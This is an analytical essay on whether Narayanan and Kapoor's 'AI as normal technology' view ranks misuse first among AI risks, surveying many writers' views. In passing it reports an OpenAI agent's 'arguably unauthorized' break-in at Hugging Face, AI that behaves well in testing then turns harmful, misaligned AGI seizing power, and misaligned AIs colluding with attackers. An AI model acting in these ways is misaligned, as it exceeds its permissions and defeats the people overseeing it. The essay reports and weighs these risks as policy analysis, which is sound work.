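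These results depend on the 2% chance of a coup, which Narayanan and Kapoor would have reason to doubt. Forethought assumes AI that is better than the best human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. If AI is normal technology, such systems are unlikely to appear soon, and armies and governments would take a long time to adopt them. If the chance of a coup were 0.1%, a coup would add only 5 units of expected harm, and systemic harm would rank first in all three rows.

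## What other doubters of superintelligence put first

If most other people who doubt that a superintelligence is coming rank misuse first, it is reasonable to guess that Narayanan and Kapoor do too, though they may not be typical.

Doubters of superintelligence doubt different things. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks the belief in superintelligence into three claims: that AI will be improving itself within a few years, that this will quickly produce a superintelligence, and that the superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. A person can accept the first two claims and reject the last, or accept all three except for the dates.

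The journalist Timothy B. Lee takes superintelligence more seriously than most doubters do. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a book review in Understanding AI, he calls people who think superintelligent AI is too far away to worry about "too complacent". The book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligent AI would take over the world and kill everyone. Lee thinks the weakest step in that argument is the one from intelligence to power. He points out that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but Roosevelt and Churchill kept the power. He argues that living things, wars and elections are so complex that even a superintelligence would have to experiment, which is slow. He also argues that a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies, and that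 people could ask a rival AI for help against it.

Lee's review does not rank AI's harms or discuss deliberate misuse, but his reasons for doubting AI takeover also apply to some human attackers. A terrorist with a brilliant AI adviser still has to run experiments and still has fewer resources than the police. A government that wants to control its citizens already has the resources and would gain more from the same advice. Someone who accepts Lee's reasons might therefore discount terrorism as well and worry more about states.

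Another reason to doubt superintelligence is that today's AI agents are unreliable. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, compares them with Waymo's self-driving cars. Waymo made its cars reliable within a small, sunny part of suburban Phoenix before sending them onto harder roads. By June 2026 its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than people have on the same roads. By contrast, companies release AI agents with impressive capabilities but poor reliability. Skorburg thinks this gap protects people from an AI takeover for now.

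The unreliability of AI agents protects people less from criminals than from an AI takeover. An agent that fails 99 times out of 100 could hardly take over the world, but a gang might still use it if each failed break-in costs a few cents and the hundredth succeeds. So how doubters should view misuse may depend more on why they doubt superintelligence than on the doubt itself.

However, Skorburg does not put misuse first. He expects the reliability gap to close mostly because people will rebuild their work around what AI can do, and "it is this re-building, not a rebellion" that worries him most.

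### Marcus and Franzen on people who mean harm

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models, comes closest to ranking misuse first. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically* (July 2025), he wrote that his main fears about AI "have mainly been about bad actors" rather than malicious robots. But he thought that people could eventually stop most such attacks, including ones with homemade biological weapons, long before they killed everyone.

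The title refers to Marcus's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity, which he had raised to about 3% because of Elon Musk, not terrorists. Marcus had watched Musk's company xAI struggle to stop its chatbot Grok from praising Hitler, while Musk talked of building tens of billions of robots. He feared that Musk, or somebody equally powerful and reckless, "could accidentally launch and spread" an AI that did enormous harm. This would be closer to an accident than to misuse, and concentration of power would make it possible.

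His 2026 statements stress still other dangers. In *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, an interview with Brangham and Norris about the break-in at Hugging Face, he said he was "most alarmed" by the lack of oversight. He read out a message in which an OpenAI agent described its own attack as "arguably unauthorized", and said that OpenAI had ignored such warning signs. He wants industry standards for monitoring agents, and criminal liability for companies that ignore those standards and cause harm.

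Marcus argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (September 2026) that a decade of extinction warnings had mainly made the leading AI companies richer, because investors put in more money each time. He called the resulting concentration of power highly dangerous in itself. He also wrote that superintelligence will presumably come eventually, so his doubt is partly about timing. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (October 2026), he listed deepfake pornography, phishing, disinformation and a recent wave of hacks alongside surveillance, the theft of artists' work and effects on employment. He did not rank them, and he noted that the effects on jobs had been smaller than some expected.

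Marcus might not see an inconsistency here, because he has never thought the order matters much. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), he called the demand to rank AI against other dangers "a bit of a red-herring". Sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, but that is no reason to stop working on sepsis. This is a good argument against ignoring the lower-ranked danger, but it doesn't help a government split a fixed budget between the two dangers.

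The same essay shows why Marcus moves so easily between misuse and accidents. His near-term worry was "mediocre AI", unreliable software that companies deploy widely and connect to everything. It can do harm because it fails or because a criminal gets hold of it, and the remedy in both cases is to limit and monitor what it can reach. Marcus also agreed with the AI researcher Yann LeCun that language models are an "off-ramp" from the road to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at virtually all mental work. That doubt is about one technical method and has no bearing on whether criminals or faulty software will do more damage.

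Carl Franzen, a journalist, states a preference more plainly. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, he is less worried about extinction than about "some humans using AI to oppress, hurt and kill" others (Franzen, 2026). He was writing in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Franzen puts misuse above extinction, but not necessarily above accidents or job losses. The word "oppress" also covers what governments do, so he means misuse in something like the wide sense.

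Narayanan made a similar comparison in a paper with Lazar and Howard. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan 2023) argues that any harm a rogue AI might do is far more likely to come, and to come much earlier, from a "rogue human" with AI's help. This does not by itself rank misuse first among AI risks, because the comparison is only with rogue AI. The term "rogue human" also covers some accidents, since it includes people who use AI negligently or recklessly as well as maliciously.

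### Doubters who worry about power

The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks people fear AI for the wrong reason, because they imagine it as a kind of person. In *The AI Safety Debate is All Wrong*, Acemoglu (2024) recommends asking instead who has power and control over the technology. In the full op-ed, reprinted in the Oman Observer (2024), he agrees that companies should make any technology as safe as possible, and wishes that social media had faced more scrutiny in its early days. But he thinks the debate focuses far too much on catastrophic risks. Someone who controls AI can misuse it, but Acemoglu asks who holds that control, whatever they intend to do with it.

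In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport also blames the companies. He objects to the "eccentric way" in which a small group of them pursues progress in AI, not to the progress itself.

Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, doubts superintelligence for much the same reasons as Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, an interview by Sahay (2026), he describes AI as a social and cultural technology, comparable to markets and bureaucracies, that recombines what people already know. He doubts it can make open-ended discoveries and points out that earlier industrial revolutions took decades. Much of the interview is about the politics of the AI companies, including the enormous sums needed to train leading models. Farrell thinks the industry might become something like a utility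 under a few firms, or a chaotic mass of open-weight models that are hard to regulate.

Farrell also complains that researchers at AI laboratories are so taken with the idea of creating intelligent beings that they fixate on alignment and neglect basic cybersecurity. Better cybersecurity would help against hackers, but he treats this neglect as a failing of the laboratories and does not rank it against their political power.

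In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, from 2023, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography the real threat from AI. Deepfake pornography is misuse in the narrow sense, but a wrongful arrest after a face-recognition error is an accident, and surveillance is usually a deliberate policy. Bender and Hanna put harms that were already happening, both intended and unintended, ahead of imagined ones.

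*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Lajoie, Sridhar and colleagues, also gives a mixed list of risks it describes as more pressing than a rogue superintelligence: mass surveillance, disinformation, military misuse and an economic system unsuited to AI. *A response to Richards et al*, which quotes the passage, objects that researchers can work on both kinds of risk at once, and that studying long-term risks helps people understand short-term ones.

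| Thinker | What they doubt, and why | What they put first | What they write about deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | That AI could seize power, because intelligence alone does not bring power | No ranking | Not discussed in the review |
| Skorburg | That AI will take over for now, because agents are unreliable | The rebuilding of work around AI, ahead of takeover | Not part of the comparison |
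| Marcus | That superintelligence is near, because current AI understands too little | Bad actors, ahead of malicious robots (2025); no overall ranking in 2026 | His main fear in 2025; several entries in an unranked list in 2026 |
| Franzen | That AI will kill everyone | People using AI to oppress, hurt and kill, ahead of extinction | This is what he puts first |
| Acemoglu | That catastrophe deserves so much attention, because people wrongly treat AI as a person | Who has power over AI, ahead of catastrophic risks | Not part of the comparison |
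| Farrell | That AI will transform society quickly, because it recombines existing knowledge | No ranking; much of his concern is company power | Criticises laboratories for weak cybersecurity |
| Bender and Hanna | That AI could wipe out humanity, which they call hype | Harms already happening, ahead of extinction | Deepfake pornography is one of four examples |

Only Franzen and, in 2025, Marcus put malicious users first. Acemoglu puts power first, and so does Newport if his complaint about a small group of companies is a complaint about power. Marcus's alarm about OpenAI's monitoring belongs with fears of unreliable systems and careless companies. Skorburg's worry about work fits none of these groups.

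All of them think AI poses some special danger. The investor Marc Andreessen comes closer to denying this in a 2023 essay for his venture capital firm, a16z, which profits if AI companies do well. He calls AI "far from a risk that we should fear" and compares the alarm about it to earlier panics over electric lighting and radio. He lists five common fears, including mass unemployment and crippling inequality, but accepts only that AI will help bad people do bad things, and he thinks existing laws already cover most of that. He thinks the greatest risk, ahead of misuse, is that China will come to dominate AI.

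### People who expect very capable AI and fear misuse

Some of the people who most clearly rank misuse first are building advanced AI. Reporters for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) privately asked almost every AI leader they met which risk worried them most, and almost all named a deadly pathogen that spreads too quietly and quickly for anyone to stop. They feared advanced models could help a bad actor make one before governments and companies had good enough ways to detect and prevent it.

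Axios adds that this is plausible but not likely, so the leaders were probably naming the event they most dread, which isn't necessarily the one with the greatest expected harm. The head of an AI company also has some reason to prefer naming a danger for which a customer would be to blame. Some leaders have named other fears in public. For example, Lee quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei on "the autonomous danger of the model".

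Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates is also frightened of what AI will soon be able to do. According to The Ezra Klein Show's *Bill Gates's Blunt Warning on A.I* (2026), he thinks AI alarmism has not gone far enough. He expects catastrophic cyberattacks, bioterrorism and mass job loss in the years ahead unless the government acts, and calls the idea that the industry can regulate itself "insane". The first two dangers are misuse and the third is systemic, but the programme's summary doesn't rank them. His foundation has made using AI to reduce inequality a new priority, but that doesn't show he ranks inequality first, because a charity can do more about inequality than about foreign hackers.

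People may also fear misuse because they expect AI to do what it is told. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) discusses AGI that surpasses people in virtually every mental capacity. Such an AGI might take power from humanity if it is misaligned, since power is useful for almost any goal. But an aligned AGI does what its controllers want, which is catastrophic if they want to rule everyone else. A would-be dictator could not rely on a misaligned AGI, so this kind of misuse becomes possible only once alignment has largely worked.

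A hypothetical example shows how better alignment can change which risk ranks first. Suppose a misaligned AGI has a 10% chance of leading to a takeover, and an aligned AGI has a 5% chance of leading to a misuse catastrophe. If developers have a 50% chance of aligning it, the overall chance is 5% for takeover and 2.5% for misuse. If their chance of aligning it rises to 90%, takeover falls to 1% and misuse rises to 4.5%, so misuse becomes the larger risk even though the total risk falls.

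Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call both dangers severe and do not say which is worse. They think the trade-off is avoidable in principle because some ways of aligning AI need not make misuse easier, though they argue that many current techniques plausibly do. To reduce the danger from aligned AGI, they recommend good governance, systems that are harder to manipulate, and methods of controlling AI that do not depend on its goals.

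They consider two objections to the claim that a misaligned AGI would seek power. It might conclude that the downsides of seizing power outweigh the benefits, or it might have no overall goal and act on habits that apply only in particular situations. They answer that the downsides would be small for a system so superior to people, and that any true AGI could plan and so would recognise the uses of power. They consider their argument credible but not yet established. Someone who accepted the objections and still expected AGI would have good reason to fear misuse more than takeover.

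Doubting that AGI will arrive has a different effect, because it weakens the case for expecting either catastrophe. Doubters can still fear scams, hacking and perhaps bioterrorism, but they have less reason than believers to fear the most extreme misuse.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use "misuse" mainly to mean a seizure of power by the people who control AGI, which other writers would call concentration of power. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists catastrophic misuse as one family of bad outcomes, but its author is particularly concerned about power being concentrated in AI or a few unelected people. The author also worries about measures that reduce competition among AI companies or restrict advanced AI to a "blessed few". Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same complaint about nonproliferation.

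### Whether doubt and misuse-first go together

This table includes only people who state a clear preference. If doubters usually ranked misuse first and believers usually did not, most of these people would fall into two of the four cells.

| | Misuse first | Something else first |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt superintelligence, its near arrival or its dangers | Franzen; Marcus in 2025 | Skorburg; Acemoglu; Newport |
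| Expect very capable AI | Almost all the leaders Axios questioned | Yudkowsky and Soares, who put takeover first |

All four cells of the table have somebody in them, so a person's view on superintelligence doesn't determine whether they put misuse first. The table can't show how common each combination is, because it covers a handful of people who chose to publish their opinions and an unknown number who answered reporters in private. A survey would have to ask both doubters and believers to rank the same list of dangers. If 30% of doubters and 60% of believers put misuse first, a person's doubt would be a reason to think them less likely to do so.

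Such a survey would also need to offer more choices than these writers usually consider. Franzen compares misuse with extinction, Marcus compared it with malicious robots, and Skorburg compares changes to work with a rebellion by AI. Each explains why superintelligence is not the main worry, and none compares misuse with job losses or faulty software. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that even people who doubt AGI should be deeply concerned about more immediate threats, which suggests its author thinks some doubters are not.

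Among the doubters, Marcus put misuse first in 2025. Franzen does so only in the sense that misuse worries him more than extinction. Acemoglu, Newport and Skorburg do not put it first. The "misuse-first" label best fits the AI leaders who spoke to Axios. They fear a man-made pandemic because they expect AI to become very good at biology.

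## Whether "misuse-first" is a fair label

Few doubters of superintelligence fit the "misuse-first" label, but Narayanan and Kapoor once came close to applying it to themselves. Kapoor's online list of articles, *Public Writing*, includes their 2024 WIRED opinion piece, "Worry About Misuse of AI, Not Superintelligence". Anyone who knew them mainly from that title would reasonably expect them to rank misuse first.

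The title is limited evidence for the "misuse-first" label. It compares misuse only with superintelligence, so it doesn't rule out greater worry about inequality or job losses, and it leaves unclear whether "misuse" includes lawful uses by companies and states. Editors also often write the titles of opinion pieces. The title predates the 2025 essay, in which Narayanan and Kapoor rank systemic risks far above catastrophic ones if AI is normal technology.

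### How critics and summarisers describe the view

The main responses to the 2025 essay describe the normal technology view in other terms. The most detailed critique is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the group behind AI 2027. It disputes six claims that it finds in the essay:

- Advanced AI will spread slowly.
- Strict speed limits apply to AI progress.
- Superintelligence is meaningless or impossible.
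- People can control AI without aligning it.
- Governments can give "speculative" risks a low priority.
- Nobody needs to prepare yet for distant risks.

None of these is a claim about misuse. The AI Futures Project does quote Narayanan and Kapoor's passage on phishing by human criminals, but treats it as part of a plan for controlling AI. It objects that ordinary phishing protection would be little use against a superintelligence.

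In an October 2025 summary for the Austin ML Journal Club, a reading group of machine-learning practitioners, Hongsup Shin writes that Narayanan and Kapoor identify systemic risks as "the most pressing concern", and treats misuse mainly as a question of where to put the defences. Shin's account is closer to the essay than "misuse-first" is, but it leaves out the condition that AI is normal technology. The Economist's September 2025 summary puts more stress on defences against misuse. A reader might take that for a ranking, but a government can need good defences against a danger that isn't the largest one.

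Other critics think Narayanan and Kapoor pay too little attention to power. The legal scholar Paul Ohm reviewed their work favourably in June 2026 for Jotwell, an online journal where academics recommend one another's writing. But he thinks they rely too heavily on resilience and should focus more on how AI will strengthen people who are already too powerful. He suspects that they partly agree, because in their book they end up unwilling to leave AI's future to the people now in charge. He sees less of this in their later essays, which propose milder measures such as research funding and early warning systems.

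In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, objects from the opposite side to the AI Futures Project. She agrees that people who fear superintelligence vastly exaggerate what AI can do, but she thinks that calling AI "normal" makes it look like one more step in inevitable progress and so discourages people from refusing it. She draws on the historian David Noble, who argued in his study of factory automation that engineers who claimed to serve progress were serving company owners and government agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that technology follows a fixed course, so her objection applies more to their title than to their argument.

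*Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objects to the word "normal". It would count sufficiently humanlike machine minds as conscious persons with legal rights, and it argues that creating them is not normal.

These critics accuse Narayanan and Kapoor of underrating superintelligence, corporate power or the strangeness of AI, but not of overrating misuse. It would be easier to accuse them of underrating misuse. If AI lowered the skill needed to engineer a pathogen, someone could use one to kill millions of people without any AI acting on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor cover this danger briefly, mainly to argue that it isn't specific to AI.

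### The inference from doubt to misuse

Since the label is so rare in print, people who hold it have probably inferred it from the authors' doubts about superintelligence. The reasoning would go like this:

1. An AI catastrophe would come from misaligned AI, misuse or an accident.
2. People who doubt superintelligence discount misaligned AI.
3. They think accidents are manageable.
4. So they rank misuse first.

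Some doubters do reason in roughly this way. For *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and 2026. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 of them optimistic, and grouped the optimistic arguments by their causal reasoning. Eight guests argued that AI systems are tools with no will of their own and do harm only through human decisions, so the danger to civilisation is human misuse. An article from Mind Matters (2025) also calls AI "a tool, nothing more", and argues that fear of superintelligence distracts people from the damage AI is already doing.

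The argument works only if "misuse" has a very wide meaning. If AI is a tool, people are responsible for the harm it does, but they may not have intended it. A car is also a tool, and most car deaths are accidents. As Koçak and colleagues summarise their argument, the eight guests count surveillance, manipulation and "harmful decisions at scale" as misuse, along with weapons.

Four guests argued instead that the real risk was AI amplifying existing problems such as bias, fraud and inequality, and that a catastrophe caused by superintelligence was speculative or far away. This is much closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for ranking systemic risks highest, which is that AI amplifies instabilities society already has. Their WIRED title sounds more like the argument of the other eight guests. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of doubters, but the two arguments are similar enough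 that a listener could easily confuse them. Koçak and colleagues also found that speakers left about 40% of the definitions in their arguments unstated, so listeners often have to guess what a speaker means by a word like "misuse".

#### Other causes of catastrophe

The inference relies on an incomplete list of causes. Grey and Segerie list systemic risks alongside misuse and misalignment, and think AI risks can range from harm to individuals to the permanent ruin of civilisation. They also expect most real cases to combine several causes. For example, an attacker might corrupt a model's training and make it misaligned, or competition might push a company to release a misaligned model too early.

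War is also missing from the list. An army could cause a catastrophe by starting a war with an AI weapon that worked as its developer intended, and this would not involve misalignment, an accident or misuse in the narrow sense. The AI Futures Project criticises Narayanan and Kapoor for leaving out military AI. It thinks armed forces are central to any arms race, because they depend on AI from civilian companies such as OpenAI and Google, and a government that wants the best weapons will hesitate to restrain those companies.

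Narayanan and Kapoor come close to accepting the incomplete list. They set military AI aside in 2025 and think systemic harms are unlikely to threaten human existence. The inference therefore fits them better than someone like Kasirzadeh, who thinks slow social harm could end in collapse.

#### Discounting misaligned AI

Narayanan and Kapoor do discount the risk of misaligned AI. Some researchers fear that an AI system will behave well during testing and turn harmful once it has enough power. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They expect AI to help detect it and point out that developers can examine a suspect system's internals. In the September 2025 guide, they write that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

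But many of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for discounting misaligned AI also apply to misuse. They expect better cybersecurity and stronger infrastructure to protect people from both. If such defences would prevent a misaligned AI system from shutting down a power grid, they should also stop many hackers who use the same system to attack the grid. Hackers already exist, while a dangerously misaligned AI may never exist, so Narayanan and Kapoor can still discount misalignment more. Their doubts about misalignment don't show that they rank misuse first, though, because they discount misuse too.

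#### Whether accidents are manageable

Some skeptics of superintelligence do not think developers have accidents under control. Newport calls the OpenAI experiments that led to the Hugging Face break-in "reckless". He says OpenAI took a kind of AI agent that millions of software developers use with few problems, added dangerous features and removed restrictions. He thinks AI companies care less about the damage they do because they believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race. Marcus also worried in 2023 about unreliable AI with wide access to other software.

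Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic, partly because they expect organisations to adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. The AI Futures Project replies that the least cautious users determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospital having decided to adopt it. It also describes how the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. The company briefly took Grok down, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions once it was back.

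In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that figures for doctors' use of AI, such as 76%, are misleading because they include harmless tasks. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The 12% and 76% figures are too far apart to measure the same thing. If the higher figure is a better guide to risky use, accidents are a greater danger than Narayanan and Kapoor think, which weakens any case for ranking misuse above accidents.

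Calling a risk manageable also doesn't determine its rank. Suppose that, without precautions, accidents would do 50 units of harm and misuse 40. If precautions prevent 80% of each, accidents still do more harm, 10 units against 8. If precautions still prevent 80% of the harm from misuse, misuse ranks first only when they prevent more than 84% of the harm from accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think both risks are manageable and never say which one precautions reduce more.

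The case for the label is stronger if it also relies on Shah and colleagues' judgment that mistakes are less dangerous than misuse. Someone who agreed with them but dismissed misalignment would rank misuse first of the three. But Shah and colleagues left out risks that a developer can do little about, such as inequality and concentrated power, so this ranking wouldn't show that misuse outweighs those.

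#### From catastrophes to all risks

Even if every step of the inference held, misuse would rank first only among catastrophes. It could still rank far below systemic harm, as in the fictional table earlier, so the inference doesn't justify the label "misuse-first."

### How well the label fits

The label "misuse-first" is most defensible under the wide sense of misuse, which covers much of what Narayanan and Kapoor call systemic risk. The wide sense also reflects their main dispute with the AI Futures Project, which fears what AI might do on its own.

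The label has some support even in the narrow sense, because the policy part of the essay discusses attackers at length, including bioterrorists, hackers and hostile states that train their own models. Its examples of shocks that society should prepare for include a sudden advance that helps bioterrorists and the theft of a company's model. In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor also singled out AI-driven hacking as urgent. A reader who judged their priorities by the space they give each danger could easily conclude that they fear attackers most.

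However, attackers appear there largely because Narayanan and Kapoor are answering other people's arguments. They note that supporters of nonproliferation have cited many possible misuses, including chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, as reasons to restrict AI. They discuss bioweapons and hacking to argue that these dangers don't justify the restrictions, so the attention they give to misuse doesn't mean they consider it the most serious risk.

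The wide sense also makes the label misleading, since most people who hear "misuse" will think of criminals and terrorists. A legislator who heard that Narayanan and Kapoor put misuse first might expect them to support licences for powerful models or a ban on open-weight ones, but they oppose both. The legislator might not expect their proposals to strengthen social safety nets and tax AI companies to pay for journalism, which would do little against terrorism. Calling both kinds of harm "misuse" also erases the distinction Narayanan and Kapoor drew when they objected to the role of attackers in Kasirzadeh's account.

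"Misuse-first" is therefore only partly fair as a label. It correctly conveys that Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people than about machines, but it misrepresents which AI risk they consider the greatest. A journalist with room for one sentence could write that they worry more about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself. This wording doesn't suggest that they worry more about terrorists than about employers.

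### Whether they avoid the question of catastrophe

Once the label is corrected, Narayanan and Kapoor face a different criticism. Saying that inequality matters more does little to help someone who asks which AI danger could kill millions of people. Their ranking also depends on AI being normal technology, which people who fear a catastrophe dispute.

The AI Futures Project makes a version of this charge. It reads the term "speculative risk" as suggesting that governments needn't focus on misaligned AI, though it acknowledges that Narayanan and Kapoor make no explicit recommendation. It compares them to people who doubted in early March 2020 that Covid-19 would become a global disaster, because that prediction relied on unproven assumptions, such as the virus spreading as easily outside China as inside it. In the AI Futures Project's view, the doubters' mistake was to think that if you know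 little about a danger, you should "act as if you're certain that it's safe".

The AI Futures Project also doubts that the distinction between speculative and other risks makes sense. Narayanan and Kapoor use nuclear war as their example of a risk that isn't speculative, but forecasters disagree widely about that too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates for the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 are 16% or lower, and another quarter are 40% or higher. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The AI Futures Project concedes that AI catastrophe is harder to forecast than nuclear war, but sees this as a difference of degree.

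One objection is that if the lack of a precise model is a reason to give an AI takeover less weight, it should also count against systemic harms such as the loss of social trust, which Narayanan and Kapoor place among the more important risks. Nobody has a precise model of how AI will affect social trust, and AI might even improve it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that social harm, unlike an AI takeover, has a precedent in the Industrial Revolution.

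#### The reply from resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reply that resilience is their answer to the question of catastrophe. They borrow a scheme from Marchant and Stevens, who describe four ways to govern a new technology: risk analysis, precaution, liability and resilience. Risk analysis and precaution try to deal with a danger before anyone deploys the technology, while liability makes somebody pay after the harm is done. Narayanan and Kapoor think risk analysis and precaution suit AI badly because its risks are so hard to establish before deployment.

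A government can invest in resilience without first ranking misuse, accidents and misalignment. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records will recover faster whether a criminal, a faulty update or a misaligned agent has wiped its computers. Narayanan and Kapoor want preparation to make a shock less likely to become a disaster, and to make the disaster less severe if it happens. They also planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. Putting slow harms first is compatible with spending a lot on these measures.

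Narayanan and Kapoor add that some attempts to prevent catastrophe could help cause one. A developer that wants its model to recognise malicious users might give the model access to their search histories and let it make safety decisions by itself. They argue that such choices, even when made for safety, could create a superintelligence in the sense that matters to them, a system with great power.

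Resilience works well against catastrophes that leave most of society functioning, such as many cyberattacks and accidents. It works less well against extinction or a permanent AI takeover, because nobody would be left, or free, to rebuild. Society would have to rely on the part of resilience that prevents these harms, and the AI Futures Project doubts that prevention would be enough.

The AI Futures Project borrows computer scientist James Mickens's joke that a good password protects you from ordinary criminals, but nothing you do to your computer will protect you from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. Spy agencies know this, so besides securing their computers, they check that their staff aren't working for the enemy. The AI Futures Project thinks controls on what AI can do are useful while AI is roughly as capable as people, mainly because they give people more time. After that,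 it sees no substitute for AI that has no goal of harming anyone. Giving defenders AI wouldn't help either if their AI was misaligned too, since it might make a deal with the attackers' AI.

It also questions whether making AI widely available helps a government respond to a shock. After a terrorist attack, a government might want to cut off the attackers' money quickly, which is easier when a few large banks handle most payments than when there are thousands of cryptocurrencies. Similarly, a country with many AI suppliers is less exposed to a flaw in any one of them but may find it harder to cut off a criminal's access. This objection is as much about misuse as about superintelligence.

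Narayanan and Kapoor also admit in their guide that, if they are wrong, they are more likely to be broadly wrong than slightly wrong, because their beliefs support one another. If superintelligence turns out to be possible and hard to control, misalignment would rise in the ranking, and the reasons for putting systemic risks first and for expecting existing defences to hold might also fail together. A government that accepts their ranking therefore has good reason to keep checking whether AI is still behaving like a normal technology.

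The charge of avoiding the subject of catastrophe is less convincing on policy. In 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents", and says that both sides want transparency rules, whistleblower protections, incident reports and more international cooperation. These measures could reveal a dangerous model early, whether the danger comes from misuse or from the model itself.

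Narayanan and Kapoor think some measures would reduce one danger and increase another. The AI Futures Project denies that there is always such a trade-off. It thinks a treaty in which the United States and China agreed to slow down AI development would reduce both the risk from misaligned AI and the risk from concentrated power. Narayanan and Kapoor count surveillance among the systemic harms they want to prevent, and they doubt that governments could enforce such limits without it.
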